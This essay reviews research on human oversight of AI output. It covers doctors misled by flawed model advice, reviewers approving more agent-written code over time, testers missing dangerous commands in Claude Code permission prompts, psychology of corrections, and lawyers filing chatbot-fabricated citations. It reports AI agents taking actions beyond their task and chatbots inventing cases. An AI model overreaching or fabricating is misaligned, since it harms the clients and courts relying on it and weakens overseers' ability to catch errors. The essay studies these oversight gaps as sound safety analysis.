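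People's own accounts vary just as much. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% said false outputs had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some people in the last group had not known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example. People whose trust didn't change may still have become better at checking, as the Dissanayake participants did while staying just as confident.

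### Doctors given wrong advice

The trials with doctors measure only reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

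Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The flawed recommendations had errors in only half the cases, so the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a lot, though not enough. The trial also doesn't show what a doctor would do on the next case after learning that a diagnosis was wrong.

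In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2026), doctors diagnosed a case, saw a model's answer and then diagnosed it again. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect, even though it gave them more to check for mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a similar result from an older study of 27 radiologists, who used a simulated AI system rather than a language model. The system's first ten suggestions about mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Expertise therefore protected the radiologists only partly, even though they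 could judge the images for themselves.

### What happens as people approve more of an agent's work

Records of ordinary use cover many more people for much longer. They show how approval changes with experience, but not what happens after people learn they were wrong to approve something.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, they compared each person's early reviews with their later ones. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Requests for changes halved, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

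Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. One good reason is that reviewers' experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, whereas steadily improving agents should have produced a trend over time. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues' argument from comments is weaker. Comments fell most among reviewers who became more approving, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however carefully they read. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that the higher approval rate would be rational if the code had improved. Reviewers also varied a lot around the averages, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

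Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a more mixed pattern among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong.

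That is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users are also the people who kept using the agent, so someone who quit after approving a disastrous action would not be among those with 750 sessions.

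Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of approvals. The company paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% for those that came early in a session and about 5% for those that came after 50 or more requests.

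Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline within a session is still striking, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. The decline therefore compares different testers at different points, and no tester learned about an error and then faced another dangerous command.

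Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they apparently don't approve everything out of habit. A plan gives a programmer something to disagree with, whereas most individual commands are harmless and many are hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. In that study, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of those the users had turned on automatic approval.

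People do not necessarily review an agent's permission requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. They saw fewer requests for actions beyond the task than people using other designs, but they approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran under this design.

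Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than trust. A reminder that the agent makes mistakes would do little to help someone who already knows this but is approving its actions to meet a deadline.

The table sorts the main studies by whether people learned about an error before the researchers measured what they did next.

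| Study | Did people learn about an error first? | What the researchers then measured | Does it test the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes, from their own results | Whether they fixed the next hidden defect | Yes |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | Yes, in the groups with feedback | Whether they followed later advice | Partly: reliance, not checking |
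| Anthis and colleagues | Yes, but the errors were not theirs | Bids to use the tool | Partly: use, not checking |
| Trials with doctors | No | Diagnostic accuracy with wrong advice | No: reliance only |
| Anthropic's paid testers | No | Whether they rejected one dangerous command | No: reliance only |
| Yu and colleagues | Unknown | Approvals and comments over time | No |

Companies that run coding agents could fill much of this gap from their own records. They could find users who approved a harmful action and had to undo it, then compare how those users handled similar requests before and after.

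### A model of fading caution

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes mathematically how experience with an AI assistant changes people's checking. The theory is mainly about learning, specifically whether someone who practises judging claims with an accurate assistant will judge them well months later without it. So far only computer simulations support it, but two of its equations are useful for thinking about repeated errors.

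The first describes how people estimate the assistant's reliability:

estimated reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n).

Here ρ₀ is the reliability they expected at the start, n is the number of outputs they have seen since, and m is how many of those were right. The weight κ (kappa) measures how firmly they hold the initial expectation. If κ is 10, that expectation counts as much as ten outputs.

The second gives the probability that a person checks an output:

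probability of checking = T + (1 − T) × h.

T is 1 if the person cannot complete the task without checking, and 0 if they could copy the assistant's answer. The function h lies between 0 and 1. It falls as the estimated reliability or the effort of checking rises, and it rises with the person's confidence in their own judgment. Checking depends entirely on h when T is 0, but the person always checks when T is 1, whatever the estimated reliability.

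Imagine a lawyer who expects a research tool to be right 90% of the time and gives that expectation a weight of 10.

| Point in time | Calculation | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 ÷ 10 | 0.900 |
| After 40 correct outputs | 49 ÷ 50 | 0.980 |
| After one error | 49 ÷ 51 | 0.961 |
| After 50 more correct outputs | 99 ÷ 101 | 0.980 |

One error lowers the estimate by about two percentage points, and 50 good outputs restore it. If the error had come first, the estimate would have dropped much further, from 0.9 to 0.818. A lawyer who sees an error after a long run of good outputs therefore has less reason to change than a beginner does. This isn't irrational, because the tool has been right almost every time.

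This application of the equation to repeated errors is an illustration that Trattner did not test. In Trattner's setting, a correct explanation follows every answer, so people always find out whether the assistant was right. Most overseers don't always find out, because they look closely at only some outputs and often assume the rest are correct.

That assumption can inflate the estimate considerably. Suppose the tool is right 90 times out of 100, and the lawyer checks one output in five and counts the others as correct. The lawyer would typically find two of the ten errors and reach an estimate of 107 ÷ 110, or 0.973, whereas checking every output would have given 0.9. A higher estimate then leads to less checking, which uncovers fewer errors and raises the estimate again.

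Trattner describes a related possibility, the *accuracy paradox*, in which an assistant that is always right may teach people less about judging for themselves than one they know to be fallible. Simulated people checked 16% of claims on average with an assistant described as always right, 40% with one described as fallible that never erred, and 57% with one that did err. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and the chosen settings, so they are not evidence of how real people behave.

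The experiments suggest that the equations are incomplete. After the error in the example, one correct output raises the estimate only from 0.961 to 0.962. If caution depended only on that estimate, one good result could not have cut the programmers' success from 50% to 9%. Nor does the estimate explain the opposite behavior of the Berlin students, who kept checking after their trust had recovered. Attention and habit probably matter as well as beliefs about reliability. The equation also counts every error equally, but an error that ends in a public reprimand surely matters more than a typing mistake.

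### Do better models make the problem worse?

Better models probably make people less likely to catch any given error, but they should usually reduce the number of errors that people miss. When errors are rarer, overseers get less practice at catching them and more reassurance from the correct output in between. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after a long run of ordinary requests, which fits this explanation, though they may also have been tired. The Berlin evidence is less worrying because students who had seen a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make more mistakes.

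What matters to a client or a patient, however, is

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × share of errors missed.

Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of 1,000 outputs and the overseer misses half of those errors, so 25 get through. A better model makes errors in 1% of 1,000 outputs, but the overseer relaxes so much that they miss 90% of the errors. Nine get through, even though the overseer catches a much smaller share.

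Inattention could also do only limited further damage, because people in both settings already missed most of the errors. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so if they had stopped checking altogether, the number getting through would have risen by only about a sixth. The programmers failed to fix 72% of silent defects in the first round, so their number would have risen by about two-fifths. In either setting, if the model made half as many of these errors, fewer would get through even if people stopped checking entirely.

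People change how much work they give the model and what kind, but this arithmetic assumes that both stay the same. In Anthropic's usage data, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. In the example above, if the better model handled 5,000 outputs instead of 1,000, 45 errors would get through. The organisation would also get five times as much work done, so it might still be better off, but not if the extra work included tasks where one mistake would do serious harm.

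The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. If developers eliminate obvious failures faster than subtle ones, overseers will see fewer of the incidents that prompt them to look more closely. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". A slightly wrong summary of a real article is less likely to have that effect.

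Loss of skill is a slower danger. Trattner cites a randomised experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without one. An experienced lawyer is unlikely to forget how to look up a case, but a junior programmer who has always approved an agent's code may never learn to find silent defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, finding these defects was associated with programming skill, not with experience using agents.

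So a better model is usually safer in the same job. The risk rises when an organisation responds to a year without serious mistakes by giving an agent access to its live customer database. The person approving the agent's actions then has more to lose from each error and hardly any recent experience of catching one.

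## Why can people accept a correction and still repeat the error?

A correction can change what people believe about one output without changing how they check the next. A law partner who learns that two cited cases don't exist will probably stop believing in them. But if the next draft cites eleven other cases, knowing that the first two were fake doesn't show which of the eleven are real.

After a correction, a person can therefore still hold a false belief, such as that a particular case exists, or keep a faulty way of working, such as judging citations by how they look. A short quiz would often reveal the false belief but not the faulty way of working. A lawyer with only the second problem would correctly explain that chatbots invent cases, then file the next brief without looking anything up. Raja Rajan would surely have passed such a quiz, yet about a year after his first fine he had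 one chatbot check another's citations.

Psychologists have mostly studied corrections of false beliefs. Their work applies most directly when someone repeats the same falsehood, as when Cassie Preston reused a fabricated quotation. It explains less about new fabrications in a lawyer's second or third bad filing.

### The warehouse fire

The *continued influence effect* is the finding that false information still shapes people's reasoning after they have accepted its correction. In the standard demonstration, from a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that a closet had contained carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders, and several messages later they read that it had been empty.

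The participants then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" Anyone who had fully absorbed the correction would have had no reason to mention gas cylinders or careless storage. Many participants still did, far more often than people who had only ever read that the closet was empty. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment, even though the two groups remembered the story about equally well.

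People may repeat a corrected error because they fail to find and undo every conclusion they drew before the correction, but they also use the discredited information to reach new conclusions afterward. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students a correction either in the message right after the false information, before they had much chance to build on it, or several messages later. Both groups drew about the same number of conclusions from the false information about paint and gas cylinders. Flagging an error promptly may therefore not stop people from using it in later reasoning.

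The effect seems to be real but smaller than the original experiment suggested. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers according to how plausible they found them. Those who had read the false information and its correction gave an average of 21.7 out of 60 points to answers that fitted the false information. The comparison group gave those answers 15.8, about 0.7 standard deviations less. The comparison group's score also shows that people sometimes suspect a closet without being misled about it.

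A correction can also introduce people to the falsehood. Laurent and colleagues describe how Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) gave a correction mentioning the paint and gas cylinders to a comparison group that had never read the original claim. This group later mentioned the false cause as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign that merely mentioning the items had influenced people. Laurent and colleagues think the correction may simply have worked, perhaps because everyone had to spend at least ten seconds on each message.

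### Why the false information survives

*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes psychologists' two main explanations. The first is that people fail to retrieve the correction. On this view, they store the false information and its correction as separate memories that compete, so a question about explosions may bring the gas cylinders to mind without the correction. Someone could therefore recite the correction if asked about it and still not think of it when it matters.

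The second explanation concerns people's mental model of the event, meaning their picture of what caused what. If the closet was empty, nothing explains the explosions. People may prefer an account that makes sense to one with a gap, so they keep using the gas cylinders. Two findings fit this explanation well. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that people drew on discredited information when it supplied part of the causal story, but not when they had come across the same content only in passing. Giving people a replacement cause, such as arson, also makes them rely less on the discredited one.

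Forgetting alone can't explain the effect, because *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that it occurs even when people remember the retraction well. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats the two explanations as complementary, and a person could easily have both problems at once.

The mental-model explanation suggests one way an old false belief could lead to new fabrications. Suppose the two missing cases supported the partner's main argument. Deleting them leaves a gap, but the partner still feels that the argument is right because it made sense of the dispute. So the partner asks the chatbot for other cases that support it. If none exist, the chatbot may invent more. No experiment has tested this, but when Steven Feldman was caught, he first promised replacement citations rather than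 reconsidering his argument.

### Corrections usually help

Corrections do reduce the influence of misinformation, though the warehouse experiment can give the opposite impression. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of continued influence, with 6,527 participants in total. On average, people who had read misinformation and its correction were still slightly more influenced by the misinformation than people who had read neither. The correlation was about 0.05, equivalent to a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The correction worked less well when it came after a delay, when the misinformation had come from a credible source, or when people had encountered the misinformation repeatedly.

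By comparison, corrections have a large effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy in which corrections reduced belief in misinformation by an average of 0.82 standard deviations. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but they suggest that a typical correction removes much more of a false belief than it leaves behind.

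Corrections also don't often make people believe a falsehood more strongly, an outcome researchers call a *backfire effect*. *Vaccination against misinformation* mentions some reported cases, along with studies that found the opposite. In the largest search, Wood and Porter (2019) corrected false political claims on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no reliable backfire. An opposing lawyer therefore has little reason to fear that pointing out a fake case will entrench it.

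### Corrections fade

People can return to a false belief after accepting a correction. Trattner notes that the benefits of corrections and similar measures faded within weeks or months in studies that tracked how long they lasted. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) corrected common myths and asked people about them again up to three weeks later. People over 65 had particular trouble retaining the correction. More detailed explanations produced longer-lasting changes, so listing bad citations without explaining how they got there may be a poor way to correct someone.

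Rules for judging claims seem to last longer than corrections of particular claims. Trattner cites studies in which people learned such rules for health treatments from school lessons or a podcast and still benefited a year later. Trattner's own example is a sports drink tested only on trained athletes. Someone might remember only that the trial doesn't show the drink works for other people, or might learn the rule of asking whether the people in any trial resemble the people in the claim. Similarly, someone corrected for citing *Varghese* might remember only that the case is fake, or might learn to open every case before citing it. The comparison between the studies is loose, though, because a course of lessons involves far more practice than a single correction.

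Most of the lawyers repeated their errors too soon for fading to be the reason. Even Rajan, who repeated his after about a year, seems to have remembered the danger, since he asked for a second chatbot's opinion.

### Confident errors

After learning the right answer, people are more likely to correct errors they were confident about than errors they were unsure of. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) called this the *hypercorrection effect*. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia is surprised to learn that it is Canberra, so they pay more attention and remember the answer better than someone who was only guessing. People also tend to be confident about subjects they already know something about, and that knowledge makes the right answer easier to retain.

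Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested whether the advantage lasts. People answered science questions, rated their confidence and then saw the right answers. Half of them retook the test immediately and the other half a week later. After a week, confident errors were still the most likely to be corrected, but people corrected fewer errors overall. When people had forgotten the right answer, they were more likely to repeat their original wrong answer if they had been confident of it. The old belief had apparently stayed in memory and returned once they forgot the correction.

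The effect doesn't always last even that long. In one experiment, *Memory and truth* found the effect on an immediate test but not reliably after a slight delay, although it has persisted for a week or more in other studies. People in the same experiment were also given false feedback on some answers they had got right, and when later asked for the true answers, they gave them only 60% of the time. An overseer who asks a chatbot to check a correct citation and gets a wrong answer could end up knowing less than before.

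Hypercorrection is a good reason to expect people to learn something from AI-caused errors. A lawyer who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine should be astonished to learn that it invented a case, and should remember it. But in these experiments, people only needed to know the right answer to do better on the next test. The lawyer also has to act on what they learned about ChatGPT every time, which takes time and effort.

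### AI errors that outlast the AI

People can pick up an AI system's errors and keep making them after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants also saw a simulated AI system's recommendation with each image. The recommendation was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right for all others.

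In the third experiment, 98 people worked with the AI first and then without it. They misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples while the AI was advising them and 33% after it had stopped, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. People who started without the AI misclassified 7% of the same kind of sample, so the task was not hard. In the second experiment, the error rate fell further after the AI stopped advising people, from 35% to 18%, but people who had never used it misclassified just 5%.

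The AI-assisted groups also tended to classify evenly split samples in the direction of the AI's mistake, although the AI had never shown them such a sample. They seem to have learned a slightly wrong rule from the AI. In the third experiment, about 81% of participants reported noticing that the AI made mistakes, but the published averages don't show how many of them also copied its errors.

Nobody corrected these participants during the main task, so they weren't repeating flagged errors. Vicente and Matute still give managers reason to doubt that removing an AI after an incident also removes its errors. A junior lawyer who has read hundreds of AI summaries may have misunderstood what a statute requires as a result, and would then repeat the mistake in briefs written without AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports similar learning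 in several other tasks, in which people became more biased as they repeatedly used biased AI systems.

People can estimate an AI's error rate fairly accurately and still follow its wrong recommendations. In a later set of experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and told another group nothing about its accuracy. Afterwards, the uninformed group estimated the error rate more accurately, at 22% against a true rate of about 17%. Yet while using the AI, that group had misclassified 29% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 13% for the group that had been told about its errors.

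In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased roughly halved the errors people carried into unaided work. It did not reliably change how they classified the evenly split samples. So the warning made people more careful about the kind of case the AI had got wrong, but apparently not about new ones.

### Corrected and labelled falsehoods

Recent experiments have also tested the continued influence effect on AI-generated material. Spearing and colleagues had ChatGPT write an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article included invented experts and statistics. Some of the 620 participants in the second experiment then read a 77-word correction saying that fact-checkers had found the evidence largely incorrect. The correction reduced the article's influence on their reasoning by about a third of a standard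 deviation, but they still agreed with the article's claims more than people who had never read it. The correction didn't address each false claim, so a longer, more detailed one might have done more.

Before reading the article, other participants read a passage about how AI systems invent evidence. This warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not reliably reduce the article's influence. Only people who got both the warning and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from those who had not read the article.

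People who believe that a video is fake may still use it as evidence. In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026) showed people an AI-made video of a person confessing to a crime or, in one experiment, to a moral lapse. Of the 129 people across the experiments who were warned about deepfakes before the video and then agreed that it was fake, about half (64) still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. In a later experiment with 1,250 people, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026) similarly found that a warning reduced the effect of a fake accusation but did not eliminate it.

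These results have two limitations. The people and crimes were fictional, so participants may have reasoned that the video was in the story for a purpose, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky accept they can't rule out. Participants were also warned before they watched the videos, not corrected afterwards.

### Learning less from one's own failures

Research on failure comes closer to explaining faulty ways of working. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) gave 1,674 people in five studies questions with only two possible answers, then told them whether they were right or wrong. Either message revealed the correct answer, but on a later test people had learned less from being told that they were wrong. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which suggests that their own failures were harder to learn from because they threatened their self-image. People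 seem to stop paying attention when they are told that they have failed.

Working out the right answer from a failure takes an extra step, because people have to remember what they chose and switch to the other option. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach tested a version in which learning from failure took less mental effort than learning from success, and people still learned less from failure. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect but found it weaker when the feedback gave the correct answer explicitly.

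That last result helps reconcile this work with hypercorrection, the finding that people learn very well from mistakes they made confidently. People in the hypercorrection experiments saw the right answer, while Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's participants mostly heard only that they had failed. An opponent's letter listing nonexistent cases is closer to the second kind of feedback, because the partner learns from it that the check failed but not what a working check would be. Spelling out the procedure might help as seeing the right answer did, but that is a guess, since both sets of experiments tested memory for answers.

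Evidence from working professionals is broadly similar. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) examined ten years of records from 71 heart surgeons, covering more than 6,500 operations with a new technique. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. Past success and exposure to colleagues' failures also helped them learn from their own failures.

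If lawyers are like these surgeons, reading about *Mata* might teach them more than being caught themselves, even though a personal failure seems harder to dismiss. But there are good reasons to doubt the comparison. A patient can die even when the surgeon did everything right, so there may have been nothing to learn from some of the surgeons' failures, which is rarely true of a fake citation. Surgeons may also learn much more about a colleague's bad operation than lawyers learn about a case from a headline.

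The pattern isn't universal either. Lapré and Cravey (2022) found the reverse in Formula One racing, where success is rare. Teams learned from their own failures and their rivals' successes. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, not including the surgery paper. Gino denies the misconduct.

### Blaming a one-off cause

KC, Staats and Gino attributed their results to how people explain outcomes. A surgeon who credits a success to good technique will repeat the technique, but one who blames a death on an unusually sick patient sees no reason to change. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies and found that this habit is widespread. People attribute good outcomes to their own lasting qualities more than they do bad outcomes, by nearly one standard deviation.

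Lawyers who blamed a mixed-up draft or a lapsed subscription gave explanations of this kind. Such an explanation can do harm even when it is honest. Suppose the partner really was in a hurry on the day of the first bad brief, and resolves to allow more time. If the partner's usual check is to read the brief and see whether the citations look right, an extra hour of reading will catch few more fakes. The same error would probably have got through on a quiet day.

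Suppose instead that the partner looks up cases on quiet days and skips this only before deadlines. Hurry is then a real cause, but it will recur because law firms always have deadlines. The partner needs a procedure that works when time is short, such as a rule that no brief goes out until someone has opened every case it cites.

A wrong explanation for an error can seem right by chance. Most AI-written drafts contain no fabricated citations, so the partner's next brief will probably be clean whatever the partner changes. At the lowest rate of fake citations that Liu and colleagues measured, there is about a 54% chance that five ten-citation drafts in a row contain no fakes, if the fakes are scattered at random. A partner who has only resolved to be more careful could easily file five clean briefs and conclude that the problem is solved.

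People at work also tend to fix the immediate problem and move on. Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) describes how nurses dealt with everyday breakdowns such as missing supplies. The nurses usually found a way to finish the task, such as borrowing from another ward, but seldom addressed why the supplies had run out. This was understandable because patients were waiting, but the same shortage could happen again the next day. Withdrawing a brief and replacing its bad citations likewise fixes the immediate problem without addressing its cause.

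Even people who have found the right cause and intend to change may not change. Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had successfully strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Behaviour changed less in situations where habits could form, and approving drafts is such a situation. Habit can also help an overseer, since the Berlin students kept checking an aid after their trust in it had recovered. But those students had checked thoroughly from the start, whereas the partner has to replace a habit of not checking.

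### Where the findings fit among the five links

The evidence on beliefs mostly supports the first link, since people usually accept a correction. The other links depend more on how people work, and it is largely conjecture that they apply to AI oversight.

| Finding | Link it bears on | How secure is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections usually reduce false beliefs, and people correct confident errors especially well | Accepting the error | Good for errors of fact. It gives reason to expect this link to hold |
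| People learn less from being told they failed | Accepting the error | Conjecture: the experiments tested memory for answers, not willingness to admit a mistake |
| People blame failures on circumstances, and surgeons learned less from their own | Identifying the cause | Conjecture for AI-caused errors, though several lawyers' explanations fit |
| Intentions change more than behaviour | Changing the procedure | Conjecture: the experiments were not about checking AI output |
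| People kept making a biased AI's errors after it was gone | Changing the procedure | Conjecture: nobody had told them about their errors |
| Discredited information shapes answers to new questions | Applying the change to new output | Conjecture: the new questions concerned the same event |
| Distrust of AI in general did not reduce one AI-written article's influence | Applying the change to new output | Closer, but participants gave opinions and had no output to approve |
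| Corrections fade, and confident errors can return | Keeping up the change | Conjecture: people may forget facts and checking routines at different rates |

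## Which measures make people check?

The most dependable measures still work when the overseer is hurried, tired or overconfident, such as software that looks up every citation before a brief goes out. Courts have mostly chosen warnings, classes and signed promises, which work only if the overseer remembers them and acts on them at the right moment. People can accept a correction and still forget it or fail to act on it later.

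No one seems to have published outcome data for any of the court measures below: compulsory classes, certificates, mandatory links, co-signatures, duties on opposing lawyers, and suspensions. The evidence consists of cases in which a measure failed and experiments on other tasks. The failures show how a measure can fail but not how often it works, because judges don't write opinions about lawyers who read the rule and then looked up every case they cited.

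### Warnings and classes

Teaching people about a specific kind of error can help, as it did when Skitka's students learned what commission errors are. A bare reminder did not help in the same experiment, even though it appeared at the right time. Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction the automated monitor gave to half of the participants, but this had no detectable effect on how many wrong instructions they followed. Most of the instructions were right, so people may soon have stopped noticing the word.

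According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Richard Rollo, a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led internal training, and more than 200 of the firm's employees had completed a course on AI ethics. Rollo used an AI search tool to help draft and condense a brief, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed it without verifying the authorities himself. In January 2026 his opponents pointed out fabricated quotations. The next day he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge decided that another class would be redundant and ordered him to pay $2,500.

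Other judges still order classes. In December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock ordered a Mississippi lawyer to take a course on AI hallucinations and pay more than $20,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). Such a class offers little to lawyers who already know that chatbots invent cases but still don't check. That was true of Rollo and Rajan, and probably of most of the lawyers who repeated their errors.

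### Signed certificates

A certificate requires lawyers to state in writing that they have checked their citations. It might remind them to check, and it makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. Judge Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, who had fined Mike Lindell's lawyers in July 2025, adopted a demanding version that December. Her *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) applies to every filing in her cases, whether or not anyone used AI, and everyone who helped draft the filing must sign.

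Appeals courts have disagreed about whether certificates are worth having. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis" (quoted in King & Spalding, *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024). Many lawyers objected that existing rules already covered false information (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback*, 2024). The judges dropped the proposal in June 2024, but reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct (Fifth Circuit, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*).

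In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five other states, took the opposite course. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, judges can disregard the affected argument, strike the document or dismiss the appeal if someone violates the rule. Someone could collect outcome data by sampling briefs from both courts before and after the rule takes effect and looking up the citations.

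The Fifth Circuit's critics had a good point, because a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* argues that someone reckless enough to ignore that duty won't take a second certificate more seriously. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* noted in 2025 that fake citations kept appearing even though dozens of federal judges had issued AI orders. That doesn't prove the orders failed, since nobody has compared those judges' cases with other judges' cases.

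A lawyer can also sign an untrue certificate. In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina listed errors in the plaintiff's filings, including two cases that did not appear to exist and quotations that were not in the cases cited for them. Yet the plaintiff's lawyers had signed certificates under a standing order that required an attorney or paralegal to check every statement and citation. The order also banned AI research tools other than those built into standard legal databases.

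The two lawyers, Fred DeVore and Rob Wilder, offered to warn others in an article for the state bar journal. Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* reproduces their accounts and the judge's response. DeVore had pasted several paragraphs from two respected lawyers outside the case into the brief, and the quotations and citations in them were hallucinated. He wrote that he had certified not using AI to write the brief, "which was true". The judge replied that this was not what he had certified. The certificate also said that every citation had been checked, and nobody had checked these. After a hearing and months of reflection, DeVore still seemed to misunderstand what he had signed.

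Wilder wrote, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." The judge answered that checking a case includes verifying that it contains the quotation or supports the point. If a certificate uses only the word "checked", the signer can decide what counts as checking. The Tenth Circuit's rule is better in this respect because it mentions quotations, but it apparently doesn't mention whether a case supports the argument. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) requires signers to represent that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but the meaning of "accurately cited" is open to some argument.

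Surgery has outcome data for a similar measure. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Ontario later pushed its hospitals to adopt checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 of them before and after adoption and found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could easily explain, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance. The results may differ because the first study, which had no control group, overstated the benefit, or because surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without changing much else. Lawyers could likewise sign court certificates without checking their work, since a clerk can see the signature but not what the lawyer did beforehand.

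### Accountability

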